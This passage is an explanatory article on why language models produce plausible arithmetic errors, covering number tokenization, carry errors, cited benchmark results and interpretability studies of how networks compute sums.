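# Why language models make plausible arithmetic errors, and how those errors compare with human ones

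## How does a language model produce the digits of a sum?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They produce the digits of a sum by the same process as they produce sentences. Occasionally the result is a plausible arithmetic error, which is a wrong number of the right length and roughly the right size. For example, a model asked for 4,738 + 2,265 might reply 6,903 instead of 7,003, and most readers would have to do the sum themselves to notice.

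People make errors of this sort too, and psychologists have collected them from children and adults since the 1970s. To compare them with a model's errors, we first need to know how the model processes numbers, which is quite different from how a person does sums with pencil and paper.

### How numbers become tokens

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits, and it always comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers usually build this list by byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters, find the pair of adjacent entries that occurs most often in a large body of text, add that pair to the list, and repeat until the list reaches the size they chose.

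This works well for words but gives haphazard results for numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that with the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 had none. Most developers have since adopted a fixed rule for digits. Llama 1 and 2, Gemma and Qwen give every digit its own token. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left.

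Even when a company keeps its tokenizer private, outsiders can work out how it splits numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study of how models add, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) used the token-counting services that Anthropic and Google offer their customers. The token count rose by one for every three digits with Claude Opus 4.1 and for every digit with Gemini 2.5.

The cut matters because it decides which digits travel together. Singh and Strouse use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 as their example:

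| Rule | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 3 · 5 · 2 · 9 · 4 · 5 · 6 | 1 · 1 · 8 · 3 · 1 · 5 · 3 · 6 |
| Threes from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| Threes from the right (forced by commas) | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the digits are grouped in threes from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, as in 080 + 456 = 536. When they are grouped from the left, the groups' place values don't match, because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added. The token 830 counts ten-thousands, while the token 118 in the answer counts hundred-thousands. Singh and Strouse got OpenAI's 2023 models to group digits from the right by typing commas into the numbers, and the models then added much more accurately.

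Tokens also don't encode quantity. The tokenizer treats 699 and 700 as separate entries in a list, with no numerical relationship between them. The network can only learn from training that they are consecutive.

### One forward pass for each token

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can draw on information from earlier positions, and the network then transforms the result by a calculation whose constants, the weights, training has fixed. After the last layer the network assigns a score, z, to every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

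p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software that runs the model then either takes the token with the highest probability or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has 24 layers and scores 248,320 possible tokens on every pass, according to *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a study that trained the model to do exact arithmetic. The number of layers is the same for every question, so the first digit of a hundred-digit sum gets as many layers of computation as the answer to 2 + 2.

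Numbers in ordinary text start with their most significant digit, and a language model writes text in order. A model with single-digit tokens that answers 4,738 + 2,265 = 7,003 therefore has to produce the 7 first. It then reads that 7 as part of its input when it produces the next digit, and it cannot erase a digit it has already written.

### Long addition runs the other way

The method children learn at school starts at the opposite end. They write the numbers under each other and add one column at a time, from right to left. When a column sum (the digits in the column plus any 1 carried in) is 10 or more, they write down its last digit and carry 1 into the next column.

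| Column | Digits | Carry in | Column sum | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 3 + 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

When 4,738 and 2,265 are added column by column from the right, the 7 in 7,003 comes last, and it depends on the units column. If 2,265 were 2,261, the units would add to 9 and carry nothing, the tens and hundreds would each stay at 9, and the answer would be 6,999. With 2,262, the answer would be 7,000. This change of one in the final digit alters every digit of the answer, including the leading digit, which a model writes first.

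The reason lies in the two middle columns. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. If the digits add up to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only when it receives one. Here 3 + 6 and 7 + 2 both make 9, so the carry from the units reaches the thousands. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits this happens in both middle columns of a four-digit sum about one time in a hundred. Nine times out of ten, the hundreds column alone determines whether the thousands digit goes up.

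Long addition gives 6,903, the answer in the opening example, if the carry out of the tens column is dropped. This error makes two digits wrong, but the answer is off by less than 2%.

Larger tokens do not remove the difficulty. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 4738 + 2265 into 473 · 8 and 226 · 5, and the answer into 700 · 3. The model must produce 700 as a single token, and whether that token should be 700 or 699 still depends on the carry from 8 + 5.

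A calculator avoids this trouble because it works out all the carries before it displays anything and applies the same exact rule to every input. Mohsenvand lists the full rule for decimal addition. Each column has two cells, each blank or a digit from 0 to 9, and a carry that is either present or absent, which makes only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. A machine that gets these 242 cases right and works through the columns one at a time gets every sum right, however long.

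Nobody can make such a list for a language model in normal use, where each step takes all the preceding text as input. Testers estimate the model's accuracy from a sample of sums, and it may still get the next one wrong. Mohsenvand gave a machine-checked proof that this limitation is one of principle, since for any finite set of tests one can construct a network that passes them all but fails on a longer input.

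### What "trained on prose" covers

Developers set the weights in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the network goes through a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little to reduce that penalty. The procedure treats sums like any other text. Where the text has a 7, the penalty depends only on the probability the network gave to 7, so putting probability on 6 is no better than putting it on any other wrong token.

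The training text includes program code, tables of figures and textbooks with worked sums, as well as web pages and books. But in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) describes its numbers as mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers, with few long numbers or step-by-step calculations. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the errors this imbalance explains, since a network might learn the general rule from few examples.

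After pretraining, developers train the model on example conversations, so that it follows instructions, and then on problems with checkable answers. In this later stage, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable. Arithmetic suits this method well because a computer can generate unlimited sums with their answers. A current model has therefore had a good deal of practice at mathematics, in addition to learning from prose.

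### Direct answer, chain of thought, tool use

The same model can handle the same sum under quite different conditions, and results from one condition say little about another.

In a direct answer, the model gives the result with no written steps or outside help. Bie and colleagues prompted for direct answers with "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The model must do all the work on the first digit in the forward passes that lead up to it, and it cannot write down a carry.

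A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer and can read back. The model runs a forward pass for each token, so longer working allows more computation. It can also add the units first and write down the carry, as in long addition. But the model predicts these steps as it predicts any other text, so they can be wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the model Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79 by the school method. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898, even though the addition involves no carry. After further reinforcement learning, the same model got this line right.

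A model that gives a short reply may still have worked through the problem first, since many models now write their working out of the user's sight. Ni ran Gemini 3 on a set of number tasks at two settings. At the high setting, it used an average of 6,084 tokens of hidden working per request and 38 tokens in its reply. At the minimal setting, it used no hidden working, but its replies averaged 169 tokens. That is much longer than a bare number, so some of the working had probably moved into the reply.

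In tool use, the model hands the calculation to a program, such as a calculator or a short script, and copies the result. The arithmetic is then exact, but, as Mohsenvand notes, it takes place outside the network. Bie and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python scripts still occasionally made errors, either because it had not called the tool or because it had miscopied the result. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that commercial chatbots often call a tool for larger calculations. A correct sum from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what the network inside it can do.

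### Open problems solved, long sums missed

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers spread along the number line. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records one independent check, at the University of Waterloo. By the next day all the files had compiled, and a second, separately written checker had found no errors. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and had also put its results into Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and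 Lean*, 2026).

In February of the same year, Bie and colleagues had found that leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably add two numbers without a tool. Every model they tested lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer, and most got some sums of about 20 digits wrong. People learn to add before they learn to prove theorems in number theory.

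The contrast is partly due to the conditions. A model working on a proof can write at great length, and Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can try again after a mistake. A model that answers a sum directly has no room for working and no checker. The newest models do far better when they have room to work. In a test on 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with chain of thought at a high setting. All three got every sum of up to 100 digits right, and all the errors came at 300 and 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got three sums wrong without running out of space on any of them, and its wrong answers had the same form as the correct ones.

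## What do the wrong answers look like?

A wrong sum from a language model usually resembles the right one. In the earlier example, 4,738 + 2,265 = 7,003, a model that leaves out the carry from the hundreds column into the thousands gives 6,003. This answer has the right number of digits, is 14% too low and ends in the correct 003. A reader can check length, rough size and last digits without redoing the sum, and an error that passes all three checks is plausible.

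Such errors are harder to notice in longer numbers. If a model drops a carry into the 20th digit of a 40-digit sum and gets everything else right, its answer is off by less than one part in ten billion billion. Other wrong answers are easier to spot, and Bie and colleagues counted how often models produce each kind.

### Ten thousand sums for each model

They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and sent every pair to every model with the instruction to write just the answer, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code, which raised its accuracy. Rewording the prompt helped little.

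The scoring was lenient. A program removed any commas, picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and accepted it only if it matched exactly. A model could therefore gain from hedging, and a correct answer was marked wrong only if it was formatted oddly. If the correct sum was 1234, for example, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct, but "1 234", with a space, did not.

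Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but a simple calculator beat them all, especially beyond 50 digits. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, so something besides the number of columns affects the difficulty.

### Hidden working

Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, but they do not say whether they had hidden working switched on. The next best evidence is whether each model used it by default for developers in 2025.

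Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusts how much hidden working it does, and developers cannot switch that working off, according to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*. Gemini 2.5 Flash also adjusts the amount by default, but developers can switch hidden working off. GPT-5 does a medium amount unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. Claude Opus 4.1 did hidden working only if developers added a setting to the request, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B have no hidden working stage.

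If the researchers kept the default settings, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models did hidden reasoning before answering, and the other three answered directly. Bie and colleagues describe the models they tested as reasoning models, which is consistent with this but does not confirm it. Gemini 2.5 Pro certainly did some hidden reasoning whatever the settings, so the results do not show how well it adds when it answers directly.

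### Close carries, misalignments and runaways

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with fixed rules. A close carry error means carrying when a column sums to 9, or failing to carry when it sums to 10. Their program compared each wrong answer with the correct sum from left to right and stopped at the first wrong digit. It recorded a close carry error if that digit was 1 too high and the column to its right summed to 9, or if the digit was 1 too low and that column summed to 10.

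The answer 6,003 meets the rule because its first wrong digit, the 6, is 1 too low, and the hundreds column sums to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. The digits after the first wrong one don't matter, so 6,903 and 6,412 would also count. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer from 20 to 29 counts. For 199 + 199 = 398, no answer counts, because the middle column sums to 19, which is far from the border.

Models can also get carries wrong away from the border, for example by dropping the carry from a column that sums to 15. Bie and colleagues tabulated the first wrong digit against the sum of the adjacent column and found far more errors at the border than elsewhere. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of the network's internals, attributes off-by-one digits to noise in its estimate of the carry.

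Singh and Strouse found no clear link between the number of carries in a sum and the accuracy of GPT-3.5. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The easiest sums were those in which a carry ran through every column, with 96.8% to 100% correct. The hardest were those whose digits suggested a long chain of carries but did not form one, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct. Some of those replies included written steps, so the figures are not for direct answers alone. The results suggest that models have less trouble carrying than recognizing whether a carry is needed.

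A misalignment error is an answer that fits the sum you would get if one of the two numbers were shifted sideways. Bie and colleagues give the example 555,555 + 123,456, which equals 679,011. If the second number slips one place to the right, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so any answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. Their program tried every shift of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match. There are at most 20 such beginnings among about a million possible ones, so a random answer would match one only about 0.002% of the time. They did not require a longer match because a model's errors tend to accumulate as it writes. Because of the six-digit minimum, the rule cannot detect misalignment in short sums.

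Runaway errors, which are answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, are implausible. Some ran to thousands of digits.

| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Hidden working by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | Off |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | None |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | On |
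| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | On |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | None |

The percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so a high percentage does not mean that the model made many errors. Across all the models, 8,081 answers matched only the misalignment rule, 9,347 matched only the close carry rule, and just 543 matched both.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro use hidden working by default and Claude Opus 4.1 does not, so the difference may come from the settings as much as from the networks, but three models are too few to tell.

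The researchers also measured each wrong answer's edit distance from the right one, which is the number of digits one must insert, delete or change to turn one number into the other. The distance from 6,003 to 7,003 is 1. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors formed two peaks. The peak at small distances consisted largely of close carry errors, which tend to leave the rest of the answer intact. Many of the errors in the peak at large distances were misalignments, since shifting one number can make digits wrong throughout the answer. A misaligned answer may still have the right length. An answer of 567,900 to the example above would be about 16% too low, with almost every digit wrong.

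### A fixed chance of error at each close carry

When the digits are random, about one column in five is a close carry. Without a carry coming in, ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. With a carry coming in, the close carries are the nineteen pairs that add up to 8 or 9.

Bie and colleagues proposed a simple account of how errors arise at these columns. The model gets every other column right, and at each close carry it fails with the same probability p, whatever happened at the earlier ones. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

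(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of getting a close carry wrong, were 1%, a model would get a sum with 15 close carries right 86% of the time. If p were 5%, it would be right 46% of the time. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same reasoning to argue that errors must pile up in any text a language model writes one token at a time.

To test the account, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they kept only the sums it got right or got wrong through a close carry error, and they set p to match its error rate on those sums. This guaranteed that the formula would give the right error rate, so the test was whether it also gave the right position for the first error. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

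The observed pattern was often close to this prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their higher accuracy on the lowest digits. The result is evidence against the idea that these models follow a wrong rule for carrying, since a model with a wrong rule would fail consistently at close carries. But the test compared different sums, so it does not show whether a model would make the same error again if given the same sum twice.

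### Tokens and shifted numbers

The way tokenizers split numbers partly explains why accuracy falls unevenly. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. A 60-digit number becomes 20 tokens, but a 61-digit number needs an extra token for a single digit.

Bie and colleagues tested whether this held for other models by applying a Fourier transform, which finds regular cycles in a series, to each model's rate of misalignment errors at successive lengths. They found a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the models with three-digit tokens, but none in the Gemini models or Gemma.

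The size of the shift is also consistent with errors that come from tokenization. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models and Gemma by one. These shifts equal one full token for each model, as if it had misaligned the numbers by a token. However, single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, because the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

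Singh and Strouse showed how much the way numbers are split into tokens can matter for 2023 models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, giving them eight worked examples. Adding commas to group the digits from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Singh and Strouse found that the familiarity of commas in ordinary text does not explain why they help, since spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well. The extra forward passes from the added tokens do not explain it either, since extra tokens did not help when the digits were still grouped from the left. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas before answering did help.

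Nearly all of the errors came from sums whose answer was longer than both of the numbers added. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right, and its errors were oddly uniform. In 91.25% of these sums, it got the first three digits of the answer right but missed the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token. For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an answer of 11851536 would fit this pattern. That answer is very plausible because it has the right length and ending and is off by less than 0.2%, and a misplaced carry doesn't explain it.

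Most of GPT-3.5's other errors were off by 1. With the digits grouped from the right, 24 of 25 errors were off by 1, all in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. These look like close carry errors at the boundaries between tokens.

The effect of grouping was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model. They suggested that larger models can better overcome an awkward split. GPT-5 did better at multiples of three, which indicates that the problem had not entirely disappeared by 2025.

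### Which digits come out right

The last digits of a sum are easy because few carries can reach them. Multiplication shows more clearly which digits models get right, because the first and last digits of a product need very different amounts of work. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first can depend on every digit of both. For example, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with 9, and the square of the next whole number begins with 1.

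Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that three small models from 2023 had it backwards: they did well on the first digit and badly on the last. The researchers ran each multiplication many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct digit. These are their averages for products of two five-digit numbers:

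| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama models confidently gave 2 as the first digit. Gambardella and colleagues think the network in effect rounds the numbers, since 600 × 400 = 240,000 also begins with 2. Finding the last digit takes only 2 × 2 = 4, yet the models produced a 4 in only about 20% of runs. Most often they ended the answer before reaching a sixth digit, so part of the failure was that the answers were too short.

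The last column of the table is puzzling, because the last digit of a product does not depend on the earlier ones. The researchers suggest that earlier wrong digits change a network's internal state in a way that makes further errors more likely. The supplied digits also indicate how much of the answer is left, which may account for some of the gain.

Training on multiplication changes the pattern of errors. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that after training on up to 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. The middle digits take the most computation. When two five-digit numbers are multiplied, the units column contains one product of two digits, whereas the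 middle column adds up five of them plus a carry. A model with this pattern gives answers with the right size and the right ending, and its errors are in the digits a reader is least likely to check.

Bolton and colleagues found another regularity in small models, three of them from the Qwen family. They gave the models bare prompts such as "99 × 55 =" and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer, too few to show any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of 16,991 multiplications right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7% of the time. Chance would give 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, an error such as 5,425 or 5,465 would be much more typical than 5,435.

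This pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, though these two got so few products right that a pattern would be hard to see. In the highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's answers, the errors looked more like those in addition. About 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by 1, although both columns had few errors.

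### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Bie and colleagues' test on that year's large models. The closest published tests each differ from it in some important way.

Bolton and colleagues tested some models from 2026, but these were small, and the task was multiplication. Mohsenvand's October 2026 test did cover addition with large new models, but they had plenty of room to work. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by the developer sanand0 (2025), gives each model five tries at each of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the reference answer for that run contained a rounding error, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong. The models were also free to write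 out steps.

None of these tests shows whether the large new models still make close carry errors in direct answers. Outsiders can no longer check this for some of these models because, according to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, hidden working cannot be switched off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can still switch it off in Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, except at the two highest effort settings.

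## How is a sum computed inside the network?

Error counts show only a model's output, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also record the values the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer. Anthropic has done this with one of its private models. Most of these studies use sums such as 36 + 59, whose answer is a single token, so the network must produce it in one forward pass. Such sums are too short to show how a carry moves across many digits, but they show what the network does instead of long addition.

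### Reading and editing a forward pass

The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Each layer adds to it in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text, and then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and, if the result is high enough, fires, adding its own fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state. The network predicts the answer to "36 + 59 =" from the hidden state at the equals sign, so attention first has to bring information about 36 and 59 there.

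Researchers can train a probe to read a quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, from the hidden state. But a probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so interventions give stronger evidence. In patching, researchers run the model on two sums, copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as expected. In ablation, they switch off some neurons and count how many sums the model then gets wrong.

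### Algorithms and pattern matching

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into those that found an algorithm inside the model and those that found a collection of rules of thumb. An algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, as long addition does for whole numbers of any length. Pattern matching uses many separate rules of thumb, each of which applies only to inputs with a certain feature, such as "both numbers are even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180". The model gets a sum right if the rules that apply favour the right answer strongly enough. Memorizing is the extreme case, with one rule for each sum.

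Accuracy alone can't show whether a network recalls stored sums, follows one procedure or applies many separate rules, because a large network could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Disabling parts of the network is more informative. If one procedure handles every sum, disabling a step should harm every sum that needs it, whereas disabling one rule among many should mainly harm the sums that rule covers. Researchers can also test sums outside the usual range, where an algorithm for addition should still work.

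A network may also combine memorized facts and rules of thumb with compact circuits that connect many facts under one principle. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish these kinds of mechanism and argue that a single model often runs them side by side.

### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They gave it extra training on sums of two numbers up to 260, in wordings such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". It then got 99.74% right on sums left out of the training. The network first approximated the sum and then refined it. When they read off a prediction after each layer, as if it were the last, the predictions between layers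 20 and 30 were seldom right but often within 10 of the answer.

Next they looked at how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers. The MLP in layer 33 raised the score of every even number, since the correct answer, 108, is even. Layer 45 similarly raised the scores of numbers with the right last digit. These changes form waves along the number line, and a wave's period is the distance between neighboring peaks. A wave of period 2 peaks at every second number, separating even from odd, and one of period 10 peaks at all numbers with the same last digit. A wave of period 520 has a single broad peak, which marks only the rough size of the answer.

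Researchers call the parts of the hidden state that carry such waves Fourier features. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model used them by filtering out either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less).

| Waves removed | Removed from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.7% |
| Slow | Attention | 99.1% |
| Slow | MLPs | 35.9% |
| Slow | Both | 5.9% |
| Fast | Attention | 78.4% |
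| Fast | MLPs | 98.1% |
| Fast | Both | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about size, and attention supplies most of the information about remainders. Damage to either part left answers that still looked reasonable. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it got the last digit wrong but missed by less than 6.

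The model had not simply memorized the test sums, since it had never seen them, and it used each kind of wave for sums across the whole range. This method is closer to an algorithm than to pattern matching, though only for sums up to 520 and in a model given extra training on addition.

There is less evidence for models without that training. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two of them, GPT-J and Phi-2, when prompted with four worked examples. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). The same was true of nearly all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but the researchers could not look inside those models.

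The waves alone prove little. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number tokens of every language model it examined, but the same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same ten billion tokens. They used a probe to test whether each network's number tokens encoded the last digit, with scores from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The transformer scored 85, but the LSTM scored no better than guessing, even though its wave of period 10 was larger. The case for GPT-2-XL therefore depends on the filtering experiment, because that changed the model's answers.

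### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a specific way a network could add with such waves. They gave three models, none with extra training in addition, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that the hidden state represents a number *a* roughly by these nine quantities:

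a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle. As *a* grows, the position goes round and round while the first quantity rises steadily, so together they trace a helix, the shape of a spring. One can picture each circle as a clock face with T marks. The network adds two numbers by turning the hand through the angle for one number and then through the angle for the other. For 36 + 59, this works as follows:

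| Clock face | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks, 180° apart | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1, so the answer is odd |
| 5 marks, 72° apart | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | 0, so it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 marks, 36° apart | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | 5, so it ends in 5 |
| 100 marks, 3.6° apart | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The coarser faces help because the network cannot read the face with 100 marks exactly. Its marks are so close together that a small disturbance turns 95 into 94 or 96. The numbers 95 and 195 fall on the same mark of every face, so the network needs the steadily rising quantity to tell them apart.

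Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well a network could add if it represented numbers only as positions on a straight line. A line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

To check that the models use the helix, researchers patched only the nine fitted quantities for the first number into GPT-J, instead of the number's full hidden state. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores. GPT-J could complete 80% of the sums using about 1% of the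 neurons, with the rest held at their average activity.

The clock also predicts which errors are likely. Suppose that each face adds to a candidate's score the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the hand, and that all four faces count equally:

| Candidate | 2 marks | 5 marks | 10 marks | 100 marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
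| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The answers 85 and 105 tie for the next-highest total. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J generally gives smaller numbers higher scores, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common.

A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 also gets 85. If GPT-J made the same mistake, its answers should be 10 too low more often when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. An error that looks like a dropped carry can therefore come from how the network reads out the answer.

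By the definition above, the clock is an algorithm, since the same turns work for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. However, the evidence that the models use it is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network performs the rotation with a formula such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, but they did not find that calculation in any component. The helix for the answer also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model probably uses additional methods. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so the results may not extend beyond 99.

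### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion from an overlapping set of models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems whose numbers and answers were single tokens, and kept only problems the model got right. They used patching to look for the smallest part of the network that could solve these problems. In Llama 3 8B, that part preserved 96% of the model's performance when they held everything else at its average activity. In the layers where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

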